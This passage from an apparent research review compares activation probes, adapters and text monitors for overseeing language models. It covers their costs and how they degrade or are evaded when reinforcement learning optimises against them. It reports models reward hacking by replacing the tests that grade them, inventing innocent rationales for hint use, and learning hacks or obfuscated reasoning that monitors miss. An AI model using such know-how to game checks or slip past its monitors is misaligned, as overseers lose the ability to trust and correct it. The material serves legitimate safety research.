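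On mathematics problems, the text monitor nearly matched the probe when it could read the reasoning, because the model often calculated one answer and then gave the hinted one. This mismatch appeared in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. On common-sense questions, the model could usually write a plausible argument for the hinted answer, and the equivalent mismatch appeared in only 26% of the cases where it relied on the hint. When Ferreira and colleagues created mismatches by swapping in reasoning from other questions, the text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

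The probe was usually the best monitor and still worked when there was no reasoning to read. It was less reliable on the new common-sense questions, where its AUROC fell to 0.53 on SIM-CoT, barely better than chance. A monitor with access to activations can therefore still fail on new data.

The researchers also tried turning latent reasoning back into text with the logit lens, which converts an activation into the output words it makes most likely. On mathematics questions, the recovered text often contained numbers from the calculation, and a monitor that read it did about as well on the original dataset as one that read ordinary reasoning. On common-sense questions, the text was mostly unreadable. SIM-CoT has its own decoder, an auxiliary module trained to reconstruct the reasoning steps, but reading its output did not improve detection for either kind of question, since readable text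 from such a module can still leave out the fact a monitor needs.

All of these results come from one very small model that the researchers had trained to rely on hints. Larger models that rely on hints without such training may leave different traces.

### What each method misses and whether to combine them

Kramár and colleagues provide the closest comparison of the two approaches on the same attacks. Their preferred probe, which uses the highest 10-token average, missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, while a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. Flash was also better at recognising conversations that turned malicious over several messages.

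A monitor that reads the chain of thought can look for a new kind of misbehaviour from a description alone, whereas a probe needs labelled examples. The text may also state a plan or motive that no single action reveals. A probe has the advantage when the model writes little, invents an innocent rationale, or does not reason in words. OpenAI's results suggest that these cases are becoming more common, but do not show that a probe would catch what the text monitors missed.

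Combining a probe with a text classifier clearly helps against jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of their probe and their larger classifier, and the combination let through substantially fewer attacks than either alone. It also beat a combination of the two text classifiers. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, even though they had learned from similar data. In the production system, the probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The final score for that traffic is

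0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Kramár and colleagues use a probe to classify clear cases and send only the uncertain ones to a language model. This combination sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

Both systems pair a probe with a model that reads the conversation. There seems to be no published measurement of how much a probe adds to a monitor that reads private reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical limit. An ideal monitor that sees both activations and text never does worse than one that sees only the text, and its advantage depends on how much the activations reveal about the behaviour beyond what the text contains. Real probes are far from ideal and can miss information in the activations and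 even information that is plain in the text.

A fair test of combining monitors would hold the false-positive rate fixed. Suppose two monitors each have 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and a developer raises an alarm whenever either one does. If their errors are independent, recall rises to 91% and the false-positive rate to about 2%. If both catch the same 70%, the second monitor catches nothing new and may add false alarms. The same test would suit a trained-in module. It could be worth adding if it caught cases that a probe and a text monitor both miss, even if it were less accurate than either of them.

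## What each monitor costs to train, run and maintain

Even if a module catches cases that other monitors miss, the benefit has to justify the resources it uses. The most demanding monitors use over 60,000 times as much computation as the least demanding, although the difference in time and memory on a real server is much smaller. Labelling data and maintaining the monitor take further resources, and the amount does not depend on traffic.

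### Operations for one transcript

Suppose a model has 14 billion parameters and has just finished a transcript of 2,000 tokens, including its prompt, reasoning and answer. Some monitors also need a 30-token question, such as whether the model followed a hidden hint. A model performs about 2 operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. The transcript therefore took 2 × 14 billion × 2,000, or 56 trillion operations. (This rule leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which add about 6% for a token at the end of a transcript this long.)

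A linear probe that reads L layers of width d takes 2Ld operations per token. In Qwen3-14B, a probe on all layers reads 41 vectors of 5,120 numbers each, according to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026). This takes about 420,000 operations per token, or 0.84 billion for the transcript. Cunningham and colleagues give 377,000 per token for a model with 46 layers of width 4,096, or 0.75 billion for the transcript.

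A LoRA adapter of rank r adds 2r(d_in + d_out) operations per token for each matrix it adapts, where d_in and d_out are the lengths of the matrix's input and output vectors. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, a rank-1 adapter adds 20,480 operations per token to the 52 million the matrix already needs. The table assumes adapters on four such matrices in each of 40 blocks.

| Monitor | Extra operations | Share of the model's own 56 trillion |
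|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all layers | 0.84 billion | 0.0015% |
| Rank-1 adapters, 160 matrices | 6.6 billion | 0.01% |
| Rank-16 adapters, 160 matrices | 105 billion | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, encoder only, one layer | 0.34 trillion | 0.6% |
| Activated adapter that reuses the cache | 0.84 trillion | 1.5% |
| Concept layer with 4% of the model's parameters | 2.2 trillion | 4% |
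| Separate text monitor with 4 billion parameters | 16 trillion | 29% |
| Adapter that reprocesses the transcript, or a text monitor of the same size as the model | 57 trillion | 102% |

The activated adapter takes little compute because the model only has to process the 30 new tokens. With an ordinary adapter, the model must process the transcript again (56 trillion operations) and then the question (0.84 trillion). A second scoring pass with a forget adapter switched back on would also belong in the last row.

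The gap grows with transcript length. For a 20,000-token transcript, reprocessing would take at least 560 trillion operations, while asking the question using the cache would take less than 1.5 trillion, including attention. Either kind of adapter needs more computation if it writes out its verdict. A 200-token review like those in Split Personality Training would take another 5.6 trillion operations, which reading only the probability of "yes" avoids.

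### What merging an adapter saves

Merging an adapter into W removes the adapter's extra computation, but it also removes the value Ax, so a developer who still wants to monitor Ax has to save A and compute Ax separately from the layer's input. At rank 1 this takes 10,240 operations per matrix and token, or 3.3 billion for the transcript, half as many as the unmerged adapter takes. The value is the same as before, apart from rounding. The monitor is now in effect 160 linear probes whose directions came from fine-tuning, and the developer can compute only some of them. Obidov and Guo monitor only 5% of the adapted matrices, which here would mean eight matrices and 0.16 billion operations.

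Leaving an adapter unmerged can slow a model down by much more than it increases the operation count. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, put rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. By the formula, they add less than 0.5% to the model's operations. Processing 8,192 tokens took 413 milliseconds without an adapter and 489 with one, an 18% increase. GPUs probably handle these small extra multiplications inefficiently, and a server built for adapters might have a smaller slowdown than Rajput's research code.

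### Reusing the cache on a server

The saving from an activated adapter depends on the server reusing the keys and values the original model has already stored in its KV cache. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, added this reuse to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. vLLM divides the KV cache into blocks and labels each one with a code computed from its tokens, the previous block's code, and the name of any adapter in use. An ordinary adapter's name changes every code, so its lookups never match the original model's blocks. Li and colleagues leave the name out of the codes for tokens before the activation point, where the keys and values are the same with or without the adapter. With a 1,024-token prompt, 84% of the activated adapter's lookups then found a match.

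The speed-up grew with the length of the prompt and the size of the model. With a 65,000-token prompt, a 16-token evaluation by an activated adapter was up to 58 times faster than one by an ordinary adapter. Ordinary adapters also delayed other users because their reprocessing created a queue, in some tests with prompts of only 512 tokens. But when long requests arrived too quickly, the server ran out of memory and overwrote cached blocks before the activated adapter could use them. A monitor that relies on the cache should therefore run soon after the answer ends.

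A developer could also attach an ordinary adapter to the original model's cache, even though the adapter was not trained that way. In Rajput's tests, this cut the wait for the first token from 486 to 30 milliseconds on 8,000-token prompts, not counting the time to build the cache. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 54.4% to 49.8%, but with a second trained adapter it fell by 0.8 points, which could have been chance. These adapters answered questions rather than detecting misbehaviour. The closest evidence for detection comes from Dietz and colleagues, whose reviewer lost 9 to 11 points of accuracy when its adapter left earlier tokens unchanged.

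Reusing stored values does not guarantee lower memory use. Rajput's code copied the cache for each adapter, so running two adapters on the same 8,000-token text reduced peak memory by only 12%. *Glance* has the same problem with many short questions about one text. Its memory use rose from 15 to 56 gigabytes as the number of passages, each with its own question, grew from 10 to 100. Processing 16 search queries together instead of one at a time lowered throughput from 2.87 to 1.57 queries per second.

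### Why time differs from operation counts

Short questions take longer to answer than their length suggests. *Glance* processed about 1,400 tokens of text in 64 milliseconds, then took 85 milliseconds to answer ten questions of about 30 tokens each, though those 300 tokens should have needed only about a fifth as many operations. A GPU has to load the model's weights no matter how few tokens it processes, and copying the cache also takes time.

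Reprocessing a finished transcript, by contrast, is quicker than the table implies, because the GPU can process all the tokens at once. Rajput's small model read 2,048 tokens in 88 milliseconds but took about 2.8 seconds to answer a mathematics problem in at most 160 tokens. A text monitor as large as the model it monitors may double the number of operations, but the total time should grow by a much smaller proportion.

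A third arrangement runs the detector while the model writes. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detection adapter processes the same tokens as the unchanged model, and the system ignores the adapter's output until the model has finished a call to an outside tool. A special token then prompts the adapter for a verdict. This takes roughly as many operations as reprocessing the text, but most of them are done by the time the call is complete.

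Probes added little delay in two reports. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, reading and scoring the activations at the last token of a prompt took 0.40 milliseconds on Qwen3-14B. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found that a probe running throughout generation increased the time between tokens by 0.2% to 0.5%, with 1 to 32 requests running at once. Scoring the prompt as well added about 1% to 2% to the wait for the first token, though some of those measurements were very noisy.

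### Memory and large numbers of monitors

Storing activations for later takes more space than scoring them immediately. At 2 bytes per number, storing all 41 vectors per token for 2,000 tokens of Qwen3-14B takes 840 megabytes. A server can avoid this by scoring each layer as it runs and keeping only the result. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), the activations from a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took only 4 to 41 megabytes, depending on the length of the text, and capturing them slowed a batch of eight requests by 0.067%.

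A separate monitor also needs memory for its own weights. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) measured memory use of 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with built-in probes, and 8.0 to 22.8 gigabytes for the same model with a separate safety classifier. An adapter's memory use falls between that of a probe and a separate classifier, since it shares the main model's weights. In *Glance*, each extra adapter for a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 0.1 gigabytes.

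Small costs add up when a company wants a separate monitor for every kind of misuse. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, ran 1,000 monitors beside a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on one GPU. Most had random or made-up rules, so this test measured cost and not accuracy. When the monitors read every layer and token, the results were:

| Type of monitor | Throughput kept |
|---|---|
| Small neural networks and sparse-autoencoder classifiers | 66–81% |
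| Linear probes, scored layer by layer | 95–96% |
| GateWatch rules | 97–98% |

The neural networks and autoencoder classifiers also left only 68% to 72% of the usual space for the KV cache, which limits how many users the server can handle. A GateWatch rule combines a few autoencoder features with logical operations such as AND and NOT, so the server computes only those features. In a separate test on 24 text-classification tasks, the rules averaged 80.5% accuracy and the best conventional probes averaged 83.8%. Losing 3.3 points of accuracy is a lot for two points of throughput, unless the developer also needs rules that a person can read.

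### Using a cheap monitor to decide when to run an expensive one

In a two-stage system, a cheap monitor scores everything and passes a fraction f of traffic to a more expensive one. The average cost is

C = C₁ + f·C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two monitors. If the all-layer probe from the worked case passes on 5.5% of transcripts, adding the activated adapter brings the average to 47 billion operations, or 0.08% of the model's own cost. With an adapter that reprocesses the transcript, the average is 3.1 trillion, or 5.6%. That is nearly four times as much as running the activated adapter on everything, so the probe would have to pass on less than 1.5% of transcripts for the reprocessing adapter to be the cheaper choice.

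The same formula explains most of the compute savings in Constitutional Classifiers++. In the earlier version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times what running the second classifier on all traffic would use, and the first classifier accounted for 77% of it. The final version replaces the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic. This lowers the average to about 0.055, a nearly eightfold reduction that matches the one Cunningham and colleagues report.

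They also report a 40-fold reduction compared with running a single large classifier on all traffic, but part of that comes from newer models and a more efficient implementation. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computation across the whole service at about 1%, down from 23.7% for Anthropic's first system. Kramár and colleagues found a similar saving at Google, where combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about one-fiftieth as much as using Flash alone.

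The first stage can also be a retrained copy of the model's last layer, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested alongside probes in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). The copy starts from activations the main model has already computed, so it adds about one layer of computation and leaves the model's answer unchanged. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the main model. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement. The best probes' performance fell between that of separate classifiers using 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. With either the retrained layer or a probe as the first stage, the two-stage system used less than a tenth as much compute as the strongest classifier alone, with little loss of detection.

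A first stage also limits what the system can catch. If it forwards 90% of attacks to the second monitor, which recognises 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%, and even a perfect second monitor could not raise that above 90%. An attacker also needs to fool only the weaker monitor, and the 2025 study did not test attackers who were trying to do this. The later tests of Constitutional Classifiers++ let people keep attacking the complete system, so they are better evidence that the savings are safe.

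### Labels and training runs

Labels are often the main expense in building a detector. The 2025 Anthropic study used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. Obeso and colleagues wrote over 20,000 new prompts for their hallucination detector. They call the labelling expensive, but found that labelled answers from one model could train detectors for others. They also published the data. For Split Personality Training, Dietz and colleagues use a language model to write the examples and to discard those where the fault is too obvious or the model may not have been aware of it.

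Some monitors need less training data or labelling. Using more than about a quarter of the available training data did not improve the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++. SingProbe needs only one safety label per answer, because its training loss gives more weight to the tokens that look riskiest.

Setting a strict threshold takes labels as well. If none of n independent harmless examples triggers an alarm, a developer can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below F only when

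(1 − F)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 5% takes 59 independent harmless examples, and a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* applies this kind of rule and sets no threshold for one dataset because it has only 23 independent harmless cases. The guarantee holds only if later traffic resembles the examples. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, a threshold chosen to keep the false-positive rate below 10% gave a rate of 18.7% on the test data.

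Training itself usually costs little by comparison. *Glance* trained its adapter in 39 minutes on one GPU. A probe takes even less compute, because the developer can save the activations once and refit the probe as often as necessary. Long prompts are the exception. At a width of 5,120, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt take up 9.2 gigabytes, and moving that much data made Kramár and colleagues' long-prompt training so expensive. A concept layer like Steerling's, by contrast, has to be part of the main training run, and adding new concepts later could mean repeating some of that run.

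### Keeping a monitor working after an update

A text monitor can keep reading transcripts after the model changes, although its developer should recheck the threshold. Probes and adapters depend on particular activations, which further training can shift. SingProbe has a separately trained version for each of 29 models. To refit a probe, a developer runs the labelled examples through the new model and fits the probe's weights again. For 70,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each, this takes about as much computation as processing 70,000 ordinary transcripts, which is little for a large service. Labels on the old model's answers may still be usable, but they will not cover new kinds of mistake.

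If a module can make the model's answers worse, as Obeso and colleagues' adapters did when trained without a penalty, a developer would have to test the model's quality as well as the detector's accuracy after each retraining. The 2025 Anthropic study lists the risk to quality as a reason not to train detection into the main model, along with a more complicated training process and less freedom to fix the monitor later. Developers can avoid the problem by using a probe, a retrained copy of the last layer or an activated adapter, because they can replace any of these without changing the model that writes the answers.

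Changes to the server are less of a concern. A model can produce slightly different activations when a server changes its batch size or numerical precision. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes under such changes, and only 0.076% of verdicts on prompts flipped, with flips in both directions. A developer would therefore not normally need to refit a probe after changing these settings.

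## How monitors hold up when training optimizes against them

Refitting a monitor after an update works only if the new activations still carry the signal. Whether they do depends largely on what part the monitor played in the training:

- The training may ignore the monitor, as when a company fine-tunes a model for a new customer. Any loss of accuracy is then a side effect, which amounts to the monitor ageing.
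- Developers may use the monitor's verdicts to select training examples, for instance by dropping every answer it flags.
- They may reward the model directly for a low score, usually by subtracting a penalty when the monitor objects.

An activation monitor's average score can fall because the model writes different text, or because the same text now produces different activations. Let s₀ be a probe's score on the original model's activations and s₁ its score on the trained model's. Then

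s₁(new text) − s₀(old text) = [s₀(new text) − s₀(old text)] + [s₁(new text) − s₀(new text)]

The last bracket is the representation drift. Suppose a probe's average score was 0.80 on bad answers before training and is 0.30 on the new model's bad answers. If the probe averages 0.55 on those new answers when run on the original model's activations, the change in text lowered the score by 0.25 and drift lowered it by another 0.25. Drift like this means the probe has become less sensitive to the same misbehaviour.

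### Which readings training can change

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. The table shows which parameters an ordinary training run would update and whether the update could change a monitor's output on a fixed text.

| Monitor | Parameters updated | Can the reading of a fixed text change? | Tested in reinforcement learning on its scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
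| Linear probe on the policy | The policy's weights or a LoRA adapter, not the probe | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probe on a frozen copy of the original model | The policy only | No | Yes |
| Separate text monitor | The policy only | No | Yes |
| Rank-1 adapter, read directly | The adapter's own a and b | Yes | No |
| GRAFT's forget adapter, read directly | Both adapters, subject to the masks | Yes | No |
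| Detection adapter with a scoring head | The policy, and the detector too unless developers freeze it | Yes | No |
| Activated adapter run after the answer | The policy that writes the answer | Yes, through the cached activations | No |
| Concept layer | The blocks below it, and the layer itself unless frozen | Yes | No |

Every built-in module is at least as vulnerable as a probe on the live policy, because training may update the parameters that produce the reading. A "no" in the third column gives only partial protection, because the policy can still change what it writes, and the monitor may misjudge some of its new answers.

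### Monitors that age

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how well probes keep working after training that doesn't take them into account. Duan fitted linear probes to two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that were actually unsafe rather than just worded as if they were. Duan then froze the probes and applied up to twelve kinds of update to each model. Across six layers and five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

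| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing weights at lower precision), three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, adapter merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Probes for personal information degraded the most, losing at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons, while probes for unsafe requests lost that much in 8%. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, which probably changed the activations that the personal-information probes read. The figures also pool results from six layers, whereas a developer would pick the best one.

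AUROC understates the problem in another respect. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points. The test sets contained at most about 150 negative examples, so the 1% rate depends on one or two prompts. In a smaller check, probes that read the model's answers lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. This difference matters for monitors that watch a model as it writes.

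A probe's threshold can stop working even when the probe still ranks examples well. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tracks a probe during reinforcement learning that did not use it. The probe detects whether a question's answer can be derived, and a positive score means that it can. After training, average scores in ten of the runs were between +22 and +27 for derivable questions and between +2 and +13 for underivable ones. The two groups were still far apart, but the original threshold of zero would have misclassified a typical underivable question as derivable, an error that a developer checking only AUROC would have missed.

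Refitting restored most of what the updates had cost. In 42 of Duan's comparisons, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the signal had moved rather than disappeared. Developers can often make the repair without labels. They run the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fit a map from the new activations h′ back to the old ones, which in its general form is Ah′ + c. The old probe then reads the mapped activations:

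w·(Ah′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·c + b)

The right-hand side is another linear probe, so the repaired monitor takes no more computation than the original. Of the 216 comparisons that Duan selected for this test, 105 needed no repair and realignment fixed the other 111. Recovering half the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but the personal-information probes recovered at least 92% of what they had lost.

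Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes aged faster in small models that were still in training. The probes' performance fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps, and realignment restored all nine probes tested. Ageing can therefore be handled through maintenance, provided somebody checks the monitor after each update and keeps the old model for comparison.

### Penalties for high scores

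Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested using a monitor as part of the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems for 400 steps, with ten random seeds for each method. A correct program earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for compiling. A flaw in the environment let the model replace the tests that graded its work, so a wrong program could earn the same 3.5 points. Without a monitor, all ten runs ended in reward hacking.

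The researchers then subtracted 3 points whenever a monitor flagged an answer. One monitor was an attention probe on the policy's own activations, trained on examples of deception from other tasks. The other was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that read the answer. The policy wrote no reasoning in these experiments. The penalty failed to prevent hacking in most runs with either monitor. The trained models also solved far fewer problems than one trained in an environment without the flaw, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer than the model had before training.

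Better training data made the probe more effective as a penalty but did not keep its readings reliable. For a second probe, Wong and colleagues used hacks from three earlier unmonitored runs of the same task. They tested it by repeating those three runs, with the same seeds and so the same order of problems, and on seven new seeds. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Probe used for the penalty | Average drift | 95% confidence interval |
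|---|---|---|
| Fitted to other tasks | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| Fitted to this task, same seeds | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Fitted to this task, new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |

The task-specific probe suppressed hacking on both the original and the new seeds, but on the new seeds its scores drifted at least as much as those of the probe from other tasks. A developer who looked only at the model's behaviour would have judged these runs successful and deployed a probe that no longer worked properly. The zero drift on the original seeds is little help in practice, because few companies could afford to run a large training job twice, first to collect hacks and then with a monitor.

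In one run, a probe became much worse at detecting hacks without any visible warning. It had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60% of answers, all of them honest. The model never started hacking, and by the end of training the probe flagged almost nothing. When Wong and colleagues tested it on saved hacks from other runs, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. The drift that stopped the false alarms had also made the probe miss more hacks.

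This damage was mostly confined to the layer the probe read and one nearby layer. Probes at one earlier layer and two later layers did not show the same fall. A developer could therefore exclude some probes on other layers from the reward and use them as a check, along with a saved set of known hacks.

Text monitors cannot drift in this sense, but they can still lose accuracy as the policy's answers change. On three seeds, the accuracy of the text monitor used for the penalty fell by 43%. Three other language models not used in training lost 30% to 34% on the same answers, so a second text monitor is not an independent check. Using a stronger monitor helped. By the end of training, the policy solved 19.4% of problems with GLM 5.1 as the monitor and 12.7% with the Qwen model, although the candidate monitors had scored similarly before training. Letting the monitor reason before its verdict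 improved Qwen's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM's.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, applied pressure more directly by adding the probe's score to the loss as a penalty, so that gradients passed through the frozen probe into a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model as it trained on toxic comments. The probe's AUROC was 0.94 to 0.96 afterwards, compared with 0.97 without the penalty. But the penalty hardly reduced toxicity, since 35% of the model's answers were toxic with it and 38% without. The probe may have stayed accurate only because the penalty was too weak to change the model much.

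Penalties on written reasoning carry a similar risk. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that penalising reasoning flagged by a monitor could make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the misbehaviour. Later work cited by Wong and colleagues suggests that the same can happen when the monitor reads only the model's output. Leaving the reasoning out of the penalty may therefore not keep it informative, even for a model that has learned to explain its decisions, like those of Fu and colleagues.

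### Why random errors do less harm

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as the real ones. Before training, the real probe was 76% accurate and the real text monitor 86%, so accuracy alone does not explain the difference.

The rewards show why the type of error matters. Suppose a simulated monitor has accuracy a and the policy solves a fraction p of the problems honestly. On average, a hack and an honest attempt earn

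hack: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 3p + 0.5 − 3(1 − a)

With a 90% accurate monitor and a 35% solve rate, about the level at which hacking usually began, a hack earns 0.80 points on average and an honest attempt earns 1.25. Here every kind of hack has the same 90% chance of being caught. A real monitor could have the same recall by catching nine kinds of hack every time and missing a tenth kind every time. The tenth kind would then earn the full 3.5 points, and training would reinforce it as soon as the policy happened to try it.

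Random errors don't fully solve the problem, though. At 70% accuracy, the calculation predicts that a hack would earn 1.40 points and an honest attempt only 0.65, so training would still favour hacking.

The solve rate matters for the same reason. The original model solves 20% of these problems, and at that rate a hack and an honest attempt are both worth 0.80 with the 90% monitor. Easier problems make an honest attempt worth more, even with the same monitor. On problems that the original model solved 49% of the time, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, and the hacking started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training barely changed the result.

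Across the set-ups, hacking was rarer when the monitor's penalty accounted for more of the reward (a correlation of −0.65), but the probe also tended to drift further. Light penalties did not stop the hacking at all. When the researchers made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and doubled its weight, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave almost nothing but wrong answers.

### Dropping flagged answers

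Developers can use the verdicts without putting them in the reward. Wong and colleagues trained with GRPO, as in GRAFT, so each reward counts relative to the average for its problem. With their rewards, four attempts at one problem might have these effects (before division by the spread):

| Attempt | Reward | No monitor | Penalty of 3 | Flagged attempt dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 3.5 | +0.75 | +1.5 | +1 |
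| Honest failure | 0.5 | −2.25 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Flagged hack | 3.5 | +0.75 | −1.5 | no update |
| Unflagged hack | 3.5 | +0.75 | +1.5 | +1 |

The penalty makes the reward for a flagged hack 3 lower than the reward for an unflagged one, though the two may differ only in the monitor's score. Training therefore pushes the policy toward hacks that the monitor doesn't flag. If the developer instead drops the flagged hack from training, that answer no longer teaches the policy to lower the monitor's score, but it doesn't discourage hacking either, and training still reinforces the unflagged hack.

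The results fit this account. Dropping flagged answers eliminated drift in the probes, but some runs still ended in hacking. With text monitors, dropping flagged answers worked no better than a penalty. Ward and colleagues saw the same weakness in their toy environments, where this method left a model that hacked almost only in ways the monitor could not detect. GRAFT also keeps the monitor out of the reward, but it uses the flagged answers instead of dropping them.

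When Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to drop every hack from training, four of ten runs still ended in hacking. Their definition of a hack excluded failed attempts to replace the tests and correct programs that replaced them unnecessarily, so the policy kept learning from both. A monitor used for selection therefore has to cover every instance of the behaviour, including harmless ones.

Wong and colleagues combined these lessons in two other environments. One rewarded medical answers that agreed with a patient's mistaken suggestion, and the other gave too much credit for detail in short biographies. The improved methods used lower thresholds and easier problems. The text-monitor version also used a stronger monitor, and the probe version dropped flagged answers instead of penalizing them. In the medical environment, the methods cut sycophantic answers by 22 to 23 percentage points,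 to about the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. In the biographies, the text monitor reduced invented detail by 86 points and the probe by only 9. The probe was trained on Obeso and colleagues' hallucination data, and it caught only about 30% of the invented details that emerged during training.

The improved medical probe flagged 48% of acceptable answers in testing. No runtime monitor could work at such a threshold, but in training a false alarm only means discarding one example, so the two uses need different thresholds.

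A probe can also select the training data before training starts. Wehner and Fritz had the original model write five answers to each of 10,000 prompts, used a probe to pick the least and most toxic answer to each, and trained the model to prefer the least toxic. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%, or to 11% when a text classifier chose the pairs instead. The probe's AUROC after training was 0.977. Because the probe scored every answer in advance, changes to the activations during training could not affect its choices. The experiment used a single seed and its results were noisy, so it shows only that a probe can still work after this kind of selection.

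### Probes as rewards, and what a frozen copy protects

Some researchers deliberately train a model to score well on a probe. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this to reduce hallucination in Gemma-3-12B. A pair of probes finds claims the model may have invented. The model then chooses whether to keep, retract or correct each claim, and writes a reply accordingly. Separate probes score retractions and corrections. The reward multiplies the relevant probe's score by two ratings from the original Gemma model, for legibility and staying on topic.

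During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text, so the score depends only on the text. In the notation above, the reward uses s₀ and never s₁, so the policy has no incentive to change its activations unless the change alters what it writes. The policy can still learn to write text that the frozen probe overrates, a weakness text monitors share. Prasad and colleagues rely on the legibility and topic ratings to limit this.

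After 360 steps of training, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model hallucinating less on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which reduced hallucinations in the rest of the text, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Prasad and colleagues reported that the probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

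Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained policy. They had the policy write 32 replies to each suspect claim and used the probes to pick the best, reading activations from the policy in one test and from the original model in the other. The proportion of successful replies was essentially the same in both tests. This is encouraging, but it comes from one seed and a policy that had changed fairly little, and they accept that further training might change the result.

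In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) combined a frozen copy with selection to train models to stop reasoning once they could give the right answer. A probe on the frozen copy scores each attempt, and any attempt with too much padding earns no reward and produces no update. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the share of attempts that the probe classed as padded fell from 27% to 8%. A separate language model that did not see the probe's scores judged 73% of the reasoning to be free of padding, up from 49%.

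The probe's AUROC on this dataset was 1.000 before, during and after training. The perfect score probably reflects an easier test, since the same kind of probe had scored 0.928 on held-out data when Parekh and Goyal first fitted it. The probe also read the frozen copy, so it could not have revealed drift in the policy. The final model solved 18% of the problems and the ordinary model 21%, a difference of about four problems out of 131.

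A frozen copy adds some computation. Parekh and Goyal needed 319 milliseconds to score an attempt, while the policy's training pass took about 533. The copy doesn't have to double memory use when the policy is the original model plus a LoRA adapter, because switching the adapter off gives the frozen copy.

A more serious drawback is that a frozen copy cannot reveal anything the policy has learned since the copy was made. For example, it would not reveal the biases that Dietz and colleagues' reviewer could identify, so using one loses part of the appeal of activation monitors. Neither Prasad and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues compared frozen and live scoring on the same task, and their tasks and rewards differed in many other ways. The frozen copy is a plausible but unproven reason for their different results.

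### Modules trained into the model

No published experiment seems to have rewarded a policy for low readings from any of the built-in modules in the table, so we have to infer from their structure how they would hold up.

One advantage of rank-1 adapters is that everything the model learns has to pass through them, provided the original weights stay frozen and training changes only the adapters. If every reading were zero at every token, the model would compute exactly what the original model computes, so training could not push all the readings to zero and also keep a newly learned hack.

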